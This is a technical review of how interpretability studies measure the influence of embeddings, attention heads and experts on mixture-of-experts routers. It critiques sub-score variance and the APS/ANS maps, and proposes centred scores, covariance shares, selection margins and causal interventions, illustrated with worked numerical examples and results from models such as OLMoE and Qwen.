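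### A positive sub-score may promote nothing

A sub-score is a dot product, so its sign depends on the angle $\theta_n$ between the expert's router row and the component's normalised vector $u_c = \gamma \odot c / \rho$:

$$s_n(c) = \lVert g_n\rVert\,\lVert u_c\rVert\cos\theta_n$$

An acute angle gives a positive sub-score, which Li and colleagues interpret as promotion, and an obtuse angle gives a negative one, which they interpret as inhibition. In their proof, they state that adding a positive sub-score raises both the expert's router score and its softmax weight. The claim about the score is correct, but the claim about the weight assumes that the other experts' scores don't change.

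A component usually changes all the experts' scores at once. In the example, attention has by far the highest APS, 1.0, but it raises every expert's score by the same amount. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax weight by $e^{1.0}$, so the weights don't change. A positive sub-score can even lower an expert's weight. If a component adds 0.2 to the first of four experts' scores and 0.6 to each of the others, the first expert's score rises, but by 0.4 less than the others.

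What matters is how much an expert receives compared with the others. The centred sub-score measures this by subtracting the component's mean:

$$\tilde{s}_n(c) = s_n(c) - \bar{s}(c)$$

In the last example, the centred sub-scores are −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which correctly show that the component lowers the first expert's score relative to the others. In the four-expert example, attention's centred sub-scores are all zero. The sub-scores of the token embedding and the earlier experts already have a mean of zero in that example, so centring does not change them.

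Centring each component's sub-scores has the same effect as subtracting the average router row from every row of the router matrix. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) centred the routers of four models this way, including a fine-tuned OLMoE. The centred routers selected exactly the same experts as the originals, and the models' prediction loss did not change.

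*ACE* (2026), which proposes a method for skipping experts, shows that adding the same vector to every row of the router's weights leaves the routing probabilities unchanged. The average row is therefore partly arbitrary. Adding the vector does change the raw sub-scores, though, so two models could make identical predictions for every text and still have different APS and ANS values.

*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) also centres router scores across experts, but notes that when a router adds a separate bias for each expert, the score plus the bias determines the selection. Centring removes only the average bias, so differences between biases still count. In DeepSeek-V3, even adding a constant to all the scores can change the selection, so centring would discard information that can affect routing.

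### Reading maps of APS and ANS

Li and colleagues publish maps of APS and ANS for every pair of sending and receiving layers. For OLMoE's attention layers, they conclude that promotion tends to be local while inhibition reaches across more of the network. This contrast would disappear if the sub-scores were centred. Centred sub-scores sum to zero over all the experts, so their positive and negative parts are equal in size, and the APS and ANS maps would show the same pattern with opposite signs.

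The sum of the raw APS and ANS is the mean sub-score:

$$\mathrm{APS}(c) + \mathrm{ANS}(c) = \bar{s}(c)$$

Any imbalance between the two raw maps therefore comes entirely from the mean, which has no effect on the experts that the routers of these four models select. With a router of this kind, no component can promote or inhibit experts in general. A dark patch of negative scores shows that a layer's output points away from the average router row, but that output may still promote half the experts relative to the other half, and the map does not show which half.

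Comparing the average centred sub-scores of the selected and unselected experts shows whether a component favoured the experts that the router selected. In the four-expert example, the earlier experts gave the two selected experts an average of 0.75 and the other two −0.75. The token embedding gave them averages of 0.05 and −0.05. Both components supported the selection, but the earlier experts did so 15 times as strongly.

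Raw APS and ANS still set a lower limit on influence at a single token. If a component gives some experts positive and others negative sub-scores, those sub-scores cannot all be equal, and the variance must satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) \ge 4\,\mathrm{APS}(c)\,\lvert\mathrm{ANS}(c)\rvert$$

This inequality is new to this report. It follows because the mean of the squared sub-scores is at least $(\mathrm{APS} + \lvert\mathrm{ANS}\rvert)^2$, and the variance subtracts the squared mean, $(\mathrm{APS} - \lvert\mathrm{ANS}\rvert)^2$. For the earlier experts in the example, the lower bound is 0.5625 and the variance is 0.675. The inequality may not hold for values averaged over many tokens. A component that raised all experts equally at one token and lowered them equally at the next would have a high average APS and $\lvert\mathrm{ANS}\rvert$ but no variance at either token.

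The variance maps do not have this problem because the variance formula already subtracts the mean. They are safer for identifying which layers could have affected a selection, but they do not show which experts those layers promoted.

### Components that reinforce or cancel each other

The router scores in the example are 2.1, 0.8, 1.5 and −0.4, with a variance of 0.865. The variances of the three components are 0.025, 0 and 0.675, which add up to only 0.700. The missing 0.165 arises because the token embedding and the earlier experts partly agree: both give expert 1 their highest sub-score and expert 4 their lowest. Their covariance, the average product of their centred sub-scores, is 0.0825. The variance of a sum includes twice this amount:

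$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \sum_{c}\mathrm{Var}(c) + 2\sum_{c<c'}\mathrm{Cov}(c, c')$$

If one component tends to promote the experts that another inhibits, their covariance is negative, and their combined variance is smaller than the sum of their separate variances. Li and colleagues report variances but not covariances, so their maps don't show whether a component determines the router's expert scores or mostly cancels another component's contribution.

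A covariance share divides the total variance so that the parts do add up. It compares each component's sub-scores with the full router scores:

$$\mathrm{share}(c) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(s(c),\, s\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

The shares of all components sum to one because the sub-scores sum to the router score. In the example, the token embedding's covariance with the full scores is 0.025 + 0.0825 = 0.1075, which gives it a share of about 12%. Attention's share is 0%, and the earlier experts' is about 88%. Splitting the shared 0.165 equally between two components is only a convention, but it does not depend on the components' order.

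Covariance shares also make receiving layers easier to compare, because they don't depend on the overall scale of the router's weights. Doubling every weight in a router with no bias term leaves its selections unchanged but quadruples the variance of every score. So if a component's variance falls from one receiving layer to a later one, its influence may have faded, or the later router may have smaller weights.

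Shares are hard to interpret when components largely cancel each other. Suppose a layer has two experts, and one component adds 1 and −1 to their scores while another adds −0.8 and 0.8. The full scores are 0.2 and −0.2, so the components' shares are 500% and −400%, which sum to 100%. The negative sign correctly shows that the second component worked against the final order, but 500% cannot be read as a fraction of the decision. Reporting the variances and the covariance is clearer in such cases.

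### The selection margin

Neither variance nor its shares show whether a component changed the selection. That also depends on how close the decision was. The selection margin of an expert is the gap between its score and the score it must exceed to be selected:

$$\mathrm{margin}_n = s_n - \tau_n$$

where $\tau_n$ is the $K$-th highest score among the other experts, the definition that *RouterInterp* uses. Selected experts have positive margins and the others negative ones. In the four-expert example, expert 3 has a margin of 0.7 because its score of 1.5 must exceed expert 2's 0.8. Expert 1, with 2.1, has a margin of 1.3.

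For a linear router without a bias, removing a component $c$ puts an unselected expert $j$ above a selected expert $i$ exactly when

$$s_i(c) - s_j(c) > s_i - s_j$$

Removing a component reverses the order of two experts only if the component contributed more than the whole gap between them. Expert 3 leads expert 2 by 0.7. The earlier experts contributed 0.9 to that gap, so removing their contribution puts expert 2 ahead. The token embedding contributed −0.2, so removing it would increase expert 3's lead.

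The following two invented tokens show how badly variance can mislead when it is read without the margin. The router again selects two experts.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, router score | 6 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Component's sub-score | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | |
| Score without the component | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Token B, router score | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
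| Component's sub-score | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | |
| Score without the component | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 and 3 |

The component has a variance of 2 at token A but does not affect which experts the router selects. Its variance at token B is only 0.000075, but without it the token would go to a different expert. AARV can also mislead. It is 1 at token A, because the two selected experts swap places, and only 0.5 at token B. Counting how many selected experts the router would replace without the component measures its effect on the selection directly, giving 0 at token A and 1 at token B.

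The margin can also rule out an effect on the selection. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every centred score changes by less than half the gap between the $K$-th and the next score. They use this result to judge errors in predicted routing, but it also applies when a researcher removes sub-scores. Half the gap in the four-expert example is 0.35. The token embedding's largest sub-score is 0.2, so removing its sub-scores cannot change which experts the router selects. Attention passes this test only if its sub-scores are centred, because its raw sub-score is 1.0 and its centred sub-score is 0.

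A similar guarantee follows from variance alone, since two of a component's sub-scores can differ by at most $\sqrt{2N\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}$. With $\Delta$ for the gap at the cut-off, removing the component cannot change the selection if

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) < \frac{\Delta^2}{2N}$$

This form of the condition is also new to this report. With four experts and a gap of 0.7, the threshold is 0.061, and the token embedding's variance of 0.025 is below it. With 64 experts and the same gap, the threshold falls to 0.0038. A moderate variance is weaker evidence about the selection when a layer has more experts, because much of the variance may come from experts that were never close to the cut-off.

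### How often the choice is close

Routing decisions are probably often close in models with many small experts. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) ranked experts by their softmax probabilities, in a setting where the router selects eight, and averaged the probabilities at each rank over tokens and layers. The average fell by more than 3.9 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5, but by less than 1.5 points from rank 5 to rank 32, or under 0.06 points per rank. The cut-off after rank 8 is in this second range. Individual tokens may have much larger gaps than these averages, but small sub-scores could often decide which experts fill the last few places.

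When the gap at the cut-off is very small, a rounding difference can change which expert is selected. *MoE Pretraining* (2026), a study of how the distribution of training over machines affects the resulting model, divides this gap by the spread of the token's scores and counts anything below 0.01 as a near-tie. Dividing by the spread makes gaps comparable between layers whose routers have weights of different sizes. If spread means the standard deviation, token B above has a ratio of 0.014, just outside the near-tie range.

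To test how well variance tracks changes in the ranking, Li and colleagues took each expert in layer 1 of OLMoE and compared its score variance with its AARV in three later layers. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.595 in layer 5, 0.708 in layer 10 and 0.580 in layer 15. Variance is therefore useful for finding components worth examining, though many experts must rank differently on the two measures. The agreement may also be weaker than it looks, because both measures come from the same sub-scores, and an expert that the router seldom selects will have a low average on both because its sub-scores are usually zero.

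They also tested whether the lowest-ranked selected expert matters for later routing. In OLMoE, they replaced the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, the tenth or even the last of the 64, and found little change in the score variances between mixture-of-experts layers. They attribute this to redundancy among the selected experts. The experiment suggests that a single swap does not disrupt the general pattern of influence, but average variances could look much the same even if later routers chose different experts for many tokens. The margin may therefore still matter in explaining why a particular token went to a particular expert.

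### Selecting experts and weighting them

A component can also affect a layer without changing the selection, because the router's scores determine the weights of the selected experts. With $\rho$ held fixed, a component multiplies the ratio of expert $i$'s weight to expert $j$'s by $e^{\,s_i(c) - s_j(c)}$. In the four-expert example, the earlier experts multiply the ratio of expert 1's weight to expert 3's by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Variance reflects such changes, but AARV does so only if they alter the ranking.

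To find out which matters more to a model, Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, altered the routing of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. They kept the number of active experts at eight and measured perplexity on encyclopaedia text and Python code.

| Routing rule | WikiText perplexity | Code perplexity |
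|---|---|---|
| Eight highest-scoring experts, normal weights | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Eight highest-scoring experts, equal weights | 9.95 | 3.11 |
| Eight experts sampled from the router's probabilities | 27.22 | 6.09 |
| Eight experts chosen uniformly at random | 117.39 | 18.69 |

Equal weights raised perplexity on WikiText by about 50%, compared with 310% for sampled experts and 1,667% for random ones. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, the corresponding increases were 34%, 218% and 2,436%. In both models, replacing the router's choice of experts raised perplexity much more than replacing its weights with equal ones.

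The sampling test does not establish Chen and Yao's conclusion that the model effectively requires the exact top eight experts and that approximate selection would be catastrophic. The eight highest-scoring experts hold only 18.2% of the router's probability on WikiText, so even the first sampled expert falls outside the top eight about four times in five. Sampling therefore replaces most of the selected experts at once, in every layer. This disturbs the model far more than swapping the eighth expert for the ninth, so the test's result is compatible with the weak effect of single swaps in OLMoE.

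The comparison also covers only the relative weights of the eight experts, but the overall size of the weights can matter a lot. Qwen3.6 normally rescales the selected weights to sum to one, which multiplies the raw probabilities by about 5.5. When Chen and Yao omitted this rescaling with six active experts, WikiText perplexity rose to 30.29, worse than with eight sampled experts. The same change in Gemma-4 raised perplexity by only 0.7% over the unmodified model. Centred sub-scores and margins are therefore well suited to explaining the choice of experts, but fully accounting for a component's effect on the layer also requires measuring the size of the selected experts' weighted output.

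## Direct, indirect and total effects on routing

A component can influence a router without contributing to its scores directly. The layers between them also receive the component's output, which can change where heads attend, what experts compute and which experts the routers select. These changes alter what those layers write to the residual stream. Sub-scores omit this influence because they treat the outputs of those layers as fixed.

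Let $s_n(c, z)$ be expert $n$'s score when the component's own vector is $c$ and the other vectors in the router's input add up to $z$. This sum depends on $c$ too, so write it as $z(c)$. If a researcher replaces $c$ with another vector $c'$, often zero, there are three effects to measure:

$$\text{total} = s_n(c, z(c)) - s_n(c', z(c'))$$
$$\text{direct} = s_n(c, z(c)) - s_n(c', z(c))$$
$$\text{indirect} = s_n(c, z(c)) - s_n(c, z(c'))$$

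The direct effect comes from the component's own vector, the indirect effect from the later layers' response to it, and the total effect from both. If the normalisation divisor is held fixed, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, and the direct effect equals the sub-score when $c'$ is zero. If the model recomputes the divisor, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total, because the divisor depends on both $c$ and $z$.

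### A zero sub-score that decides the selection

An invented model has two numbers in its residual stream, and each of its routers selects one expert. Normalisation would not change any selection, so the example omits it. The token embedding is (−1, 1), and an attention head in layer 0 writes (2, 0).

The layer-1 router has the row (1, 0) for expert P and (−1, 0) for expert Q. Its input is (1, 1), so it selects P, which writes (0, −3). Expert Q would have written (0, 1). The layer-2 router has the row (0, 1) for expert X and (0, −1) for expert Y. With P's output added, its input is (1, −2), so it gives X a score of −2 and Y a score of 2, and selects Y.

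The head's second number is zero, so its sub-scores for X and Y are both zero. But without the head, layer 1 would have selected Q, and layer 2 would have received (−1, 2) and selected X. The head changes layer 2's selection from X to Y by causing layer 1 to select expert P instead of Q. Its direct effect on Y's score is 0, and its total effect is 4.

| Change to the model | Input to the layer-2 router | Selected expert |
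|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −2) | Y |
| Delete the head's vector at the layer-2 router only | (−1, −2) | Y |
| Delete the head's output and rerun all later layers | (−1, 2) | X |
| Delete the head's vector at the layer-1 router only, then rerun | (1, 2) | X |
| Delete the head's output but force layer 1 to use P | (−1, −2) | Y |

Replacing experts in earlier layers often changes which experts later layers select. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one selected expert in each of two or three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, at the last token of multiple-choice questions. At least one other later layer then selected a different set of experts in 91.5% of cases for Qwen and 83.5% for Gemma. On average, the selection changed in 3.2 other layers for Qwen and 2.3 for Gemma.

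### Deleting sub-scores and rerunning the model

The intervention that requires the least compute is to delete a component's sub-scores at one router and rank the experts again, as in the calculation of AARV. This measures the component's direct effect on that router's selection. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses a similar test for routers that take a second input besides the hidden state. It reduces that input's term to zero in steps and counts how often the two selected experts change, without passing the new selection on to later layers.

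Researchers measure the total effect by replacing a component's output during a run and letting all later attention layers, routers and experts respond. Junzhuo Li and colleagues did this in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) by suppressing one attention head in Qwen 1.5-MoE. They also forced the model to use a particular expert whatever its router score, as in the last row of the table. Replacing a component's output can give a different result from deleting its sub-scores. In OLMoE, Wengang Li and colleagues found that zeroing the output of M1E9 (expert 9 of layer 1) also removed layer 4's strong influence on later routers, while deleting M1E9's sub-scores did not.

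A researcher can remove an expert either after or before selection. If the expert's output is zeroed after selection, the layer adds up fewer outputs. If the expert is excluded before selection, the next expert in the ranking takes its place and the weights may change. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps the original routing decision when it measures an expert's contribution, so by design its measurements exclude rerouting.

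### Zero, mean and counterfactual replacements

The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to an expert's score at one token, 2.9 on average over a large collection of text, and 2.5 at the matching token of a comparison text. With the divisor fixed, the score falls by 3.0 if the head's output is replaced with zero, by 0.1 if it is replaced with its mean, and by 0.5 if it is replaced with the output from the comparison text.

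Zeroing removes everything the head wrote, including a constant part that later layers may depend on at every token. Replacing the output with its mean keeps that constant part and removes only what is particular to this token. A counterfactual replacement tests the difference between two texts, such as "self" in Python code and "self" in an ordinary sentence, so the choice of comparison text determines what the test measures. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) also describes drawing the comparison text at random from the same dataset. For an expert, the researcher must also decide which tokens to average over, because the expert writes nothing at tokens where the router did not select it.

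Any of these replacements can put the model in a state it would never reach on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small network in which adding the mean difference between two classes flips the network's decision, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input.

### Compensation by later components

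Removing a component can also have little effect because later components compensate for it. Suppose a head gives an expert a sub-score of 2.0. When a researcher removes the head, a later head attends to the same words and adds 1.8 to that expert's score. The total effect is only 0.2, which shows that the model can do without the head but does not measure the 2.0 that the head contributed in the original run.

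Wengang Li and colleagues tentatively identified one such backup head in OLMoE, using a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Part of any apparent compensation may only be rescaling, as in the earlier example of backup heads. To separate a component's own contribution from the response of later components, a researcher can freeze the later components at their original outputs, which leaves the direct effect, or remove the component and its suspected backup together.

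### Path patching

Path patching measures the effect that passes along a chosen route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to study how attention heads in GPT-2 small work together. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on an original text and a comparison text, and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run the original text again with the sending head's output taken from the comparison text and the other heads frozen at their original outputs. Record what the receiving component would compute.
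3. Run the original text once more, insert the recorded value at the receiving component, and let everything after it respond.

In step 2, the model recomputes its feed-forward layers, so the measured effect includes paths through them. In a mixture-of-experts model, those layers contain the experts, so using the same procedure would let intermediate routers switch experts. To isolate the direct effect on a router, researchers must also freeze the outputs of the intermediate experts. Only one term in the router's input then changes, so they can use the simple method in *Observable Propagation* (2023), which subtracts the component's original output from the input and adds its replacement.

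Longer routes need the full procedure. The fourth row of the table above shows an example, in which only what the head sends through layer 1 changes and its direct contribution to layer 2 stays in place. Real models have far too many routes to test individually. In OLMoE, there are seven attention and mixture-of-experts layers between the output of layer 1 and the router of layer 5, and a route can enter or skip each one, which gives 128 routes at a single token position, 127 of them indirect.

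Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test sets of routes. They feed the comparison text into every route that should be unimportant if a hypothesis is right, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. In a two-layer model, they tested a standard explanation of induction heads, which continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. On a scale where 100% means no change in the loss on any example, the first set of routes explained 28.2% and a larger set 48.6%, so even a plausible account of a few routes can miss much of the mechanism.

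### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the single before-and-after comparison with a gradual change. The researcher moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline $x_0$ to their actual values $x$, computes the gradient of an output $f$ at many points, and averages:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If $f$ is smooth along the line, the attributions $A_i$ add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, a property called completeness.

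*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) works this out for attention weights, which come from a softmax over summed contributions. The same formula can divide a router's softmax probability among components, an application that is new here:

$$A_n(c) = \int_0^1 p_n(\alpha)\Big(s_n(c) - \sum_j p_j(\alpha)\, s_j(c)\Big)\, d\alpha, \qquad p(\alpha) = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha s)$$

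In the earlier example with four experts, expert 1 has a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.25 if all scores were zero. The token embedding accounts for 0.06 of the 0.28 increase, the experts in earlier layers for 0.22, and attention for none, because attention raised all the scores equally. These attributions still cover only direct effects, since they use the sub-scores from one run.

Applying the method to the whole model would include indirect effects, but expert selection breaks the smoothness that completeness requires. In the model with experts P and Q, let the head's output grow gradually from (0, 0) to (2, 0). Layer 1 switches from Q to P halfway, and Y's score jumps from −2 to 2. Everywhere else the score is flat and its gradient is zero, so integrated gradients gives the head no credit for a total effect of 4. For a path $f(t)$ that jumps at points $\tau_j$, the full change is

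$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

and gradients recover only the integral.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the resulting gap in OLMoE when attributing output logits to input tokens. With routing recomputed along the path, the attributions failed to account for a median of 121% of the change in the logits with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Fixing the expert selection reduced these figures to 37% and 17%.

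Xu and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they predicted how replacing experts would change the gap between two answers' logits. In Qwen3.6, a method using first and second derivatives at five points had an average error of 0.055, and using 20 points barely reduced it. Holding the later expert selections fixed in the running model cut the error to 0.00025, although the replacements still had 91% of their usual average effect. This does not mean that switching experts caused only 9% of the effect, because the two conditions measure different effects and changes can cancel.

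Their own method, which estimates the effect of later switches, reduced the error by 60–63% in Qwen and 22–47% in Gemma compared with the five-point method. It currently takes more compute than running the edited model. For a small number of interventions, rerunning the model takes less compute and gives an exact result.

### Routing statistics and single-token ablations

Running a separate intervention for every component and token takes a lot of compute, so it would help if averages over many tokens could predict the results. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this for four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to prune: how often the router selected an expert, its average weight when selected, the average size of its activations and their standard deviation. They studied OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on encyclopaedia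 text.

For each statistic, they sampled 200 token positions in each of five layers per model. At each position, they zeroed the selected expert with the highest value and measured the change in the model's next-token loss, then did the same for the one with the lowest value. If a statistic was useful, zeroing the highest-valued expert should have produced a larger loss, but none of the statistics showed this reliably. In all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, the standardised difference (Cohen's $d$) stayed below 0.23, and its sign varied between layers.

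As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their router weights at the token itself. This gave a difference of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer ($p = 0.0013$), which they take as evidence that the experiment could detect a real effect. But the control differs less from the pruning statistics than they suggest. One pruning statistic reached 0.222 in Qwen's last layer, and they dismissed it because a second test gave a $p$-value of 0.036, above the corrected threshold. The control's second test gave a $p$-value of 0.019, also above its corrected threshold of 0.01. The results rule out strong predictors, but 200 tokens per combination are too few to exclude weak ones.

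A further experiment suggests why the choice of expert often made little difference. Removing the seven highest-weighted of OLMoE's eight selected experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats in the tested layers from 0 to 9, and by 0.431 nats in layer 15. Even in layer 15, the median increase was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, so the average describes neither typical tokens nor the worst-affected ones well.

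Engmann and colleagues conclude that population-level routing statistics do not justify predictions about interventions on single tokens. They did not test score variance, and they measured loss instead of later routing, so their result is only a warning about using averaged score variance. The warning is reasonable, because an expert with a variance of 5 at 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with a variance of 0.05 everywhere. A token's own sub-scores are a safer guide to a component's direct effect there, though they do not show what happens when the model reruns. A direct test of average variance would zero high- and low-variance experts at the same tokens and count how many later selections change.

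### Whether a different selection would have mattered

Explaining why a router selected certain experts does not show that the selection affected the model's output. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's selection with 32 sampled alternatives, each with the same number of experts, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. For each alternative, the model recomputed the later layers and the probability of the next token in a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

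In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 79% of tokens received an average probability above 90% from the alternative selections of experts. For these tokens, the best selection improved on the router's by only 0.2 percentage points. For the 7% of tokens where that average was 50% or less, the router's selection gave the correct token a probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best of the 33 selections. The best of 33 selections will usually beat any single one, so this gap overstates how badly the router chose. But the router's selection was the best for only 0.8% of these tokens, whereas a random pick from the 33 would be the best for 3%.

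Retraining only the last router toward better selections slightly improved the model's success rate on competition mathematics, so some of these choices did affect final answers. But making a token more probable doesn't always change the text. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), forcing the experts associated with a concept made related words more probable but left the generated text largely unchanged, while forcing those associated with a format did change it.

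## The influence of token embeddings and attention heads

In OLMoE, the layer 0 router receives only two vectors, the token embedding and the output of attention layer 0. Each later router receives one more attention output and one more mixture-of-experts output than the router before it, so more vectors can influence its choice of experts. Wengang Li and colleagues used score variance and the average positive and negative scores (APS and ANS) to measure how quickly the influence of the token embedding and first attention output fades.

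### Short web texts

The researchers sampled texts at random from C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, and cut each to its first 32 tokens. They used 1,000 texts, apparently for the embedding experiments, and 5,000 for the attention and mixture-of-experts layers. The averages leave out each text's first token, so the larger sample covers 31 positions per text, or 155,000 in all.

Tests on such short texts could miss much of what attention does. A token after the first has only 16 tokens before it on average. A head that links a pronoun to a name several paragraphs back, or finds an earlier use of a rare phrase, will usually have no match, and its sub-scores will then reflect its default output. Attention would not necessarily be more influential in longer texts, because a head that spreads its weights over thousands of positions averages many value vectors, which may partly cancel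 out. The results describe routing at the start of a document, and attention could have more or less influence later.

Li and colleagues found the same patterns in OLMoE on texts about mathematics, with small differences in magnitude. The patterns also persisted when they changed the number of experts selected per token from 8 to 4, 16 or all 64. With all 64 experts active there is no selection, so the pattern of attention's influence does not depend on leaving experts out.

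### Token embeddings

For each token, they collected the embedding's sub-scores for all experts, which makes 1,024 numbers in OLMoE. They plotted the tokens with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. Most tokens clustered by part of speech. Function words such as determiners and conjunctions formed separate clusters, while nouns, verbs and other content words overlapped. They suggest that the overlap arises because a word like "drink" can be a noun or a verb. They write this about function words, which is an obvious slip.

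The formula for a sub-score limits what these clusters can show. For a token embedding, the numerator depends only on the word and the receiving layer. Context affects only the divisor $\rho$, which scales all the sub-scores in a layer equally. The noun and verb "drink" therefore give a layer's experts sub-scores in the same proportions, so if a router treats them differently, the difference must come from an attention head.

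Function words may also form separate clusters simply because words such as "the" and "of" occur very often, so a tight cluster could consist mostly of copies of the same few words. A plot with one point for each distinct word would show whether embeddings with the same part of speech favour the same experts. Lead tokens also formed a cluster, which by the same formula can only be an effect of $\rho$.

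The variance of the embedding's sub-scores was high at OLMoE's first two routers and fell quickly after that. The embedding stays in the residual stream unchanged, but later layers add to the stream, and normalisation keeps the router's input roughly constant in size, so the embedding becomes a smaller part of that input. If the stream's size $\rho$ grows from 1 to 3, the variance of the embedding's sub-scores falls to a ninth, even if the later router is just as sensitive to the embedding's direction.

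The token embedding loses direct influence on later routers, but the identity of the word can still affect them, because attention heads and experts respond to the embedding and write vectors that depend on it. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues found an expert in layer 7 of OLMoE that received geographical names. The router may have sent those tokens to it because earlier layers had detected the names.

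### Attention layers

In OLMoE, the score variance of attention layers peaked between attention layer 0 and the router of the same block, then declined gradually at later routers. Attention layers 0 and 1 had more influence than those in the middle of the model. Li and colleagues found that early attention layers generally had a high variance at nearby routers in all four models. In Qwen3, some attention layers also stood out from their neighbours across many receiving layers.

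Growth of the residual stream probably explains much of the decline with distance. The length of each attention layer's output, measured after normalisation at successive routers, gradually decreased with depth. The output vector doesn't change after the layer has written it, so the decrease must come from a larger divisor or from smaller learned factors in $\gamma$.

At routers 0 to 3, attention layers usually had a higher variance than mixture-of-experts layers, and at later routers the order reversed. The result at router 0 is inevitable because no expert has run yet. The comparison also treats each layer separately, but router 10 receives 11 attention outputs, and if these tend to favour the same experts, their combined effect could be much larger than the separate variances suggest. Li and colleagues propose compressing attention layers with low variance, but such a layer may still be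 important for predicting the next token, or for later routers because it affects the layers in between.

### Does inhibition reach further than promotion?

Li and colleagues conclude that promotion is local and inhibition reaches further. Besides the lack of centring, a problem with this conclusion is that their own description of the OLMoE maps does not support it. Each column of a map is a sending layer and each row a receiving layer, so cells near the diagonal connect neighbouring layers. They report positive scores in the columns for attention layers 0 and 1. They report negative scores in the column for layer 0 and across most of the area on or near the diagonal, with larger magnitudes for later sending layers.

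On that description, much of the inhibition passes between nearby layers, and it is widespread only in that it occurs at almost every depth. The positive scores from layers 0 and 1 are not described as confined to nearby routers.

They also write that positive averages are generally smaller than negative ones, with Mixtral as an apparent exception. The colour scales of their attention maps suggest that DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a clearer exception:

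| Model | Largest APS marked on the scale | Largest ANS marked on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.10 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.3 | −4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The most extreme pair of layers sets the range of each scale, so typical pairs may look different. Even so, the four models do not all show the same pattern.

A strongly negative average can have little effect on which experts are selected. In Qwen3, at least one attention layer has an ANS of about −4 at some router, but the variance scale for the same maps ends below 1, so the standard deviation is also below 1. Most of that reduction must therefore be common to all 128 experts, so it does not affect the selection.

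### Individual heads

Li and colleagues examined individual heads in two models, OLMoE (256 heads) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (432 heads). They measured each head's sub-scores only at the router in the head's own block. Attention layers in OLMoE usually have the most influence there, but measuring only at that router would miss a head whose influence peaks several layers later.

In OLMoE, the heads with high variance were mainly in layers 0 and 1. The colour scale runs from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the highest-variance heads had roughly a thousand times the variance of the lowest. Heads with higher variance usually also had sub-scores of larger magnitude.

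Many heads gave experts mostly negative sub-scores, but a few, including A7H15 (head 15 of attention layer 7) and A9H6, gave mostly positive ones. As with whole layers, positive sub-scores do not necessarily mean that these two heads help the selected experts more than other heads do.

A0H1 had both large positive and large negative scores. If both occur at the same token, the head separates the experts. For example, an APS of 0.2 and an ANS of −0.2 at one token imply a variance of at least 0.16, by the inequality derived earlier. But the published scores are averages, so A0H1 may instead raise most experts at some tokens and lower them at others.

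### Heads that copy a name

These averages don't measure what a head contributes to any particular task, so Li and colleagues studied indirect object identification, the task for which researchers first developed path patching in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, "Mary".

They generated 5,000 such prompts and used path patching to measure how each head's output affected the difference between the two names' logits at the last position. From these effects and the heads' attention patterns, they identified several kinds of head in OLMoE:

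| Kind of head | Function | Heads in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Attends to an earlier name and raises its logit | A12H12, A13H8, A13H10, A13H11 |
| Negative name mover | Attends to an earlier name and lowers its logit | A13H1, A13H2, A13H5 |
| Backup name mover | Takes over when researchers disable the name movers | Possibly A12H10 |
| S-inhibition head | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | Possibly A12H3 |

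The last label is doubtful. Li and colleagues chose it because A12H3 attended more to "Mary" than to either "John", but the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name. A12H3's attention to "Mary" makes it look more like a name mover.

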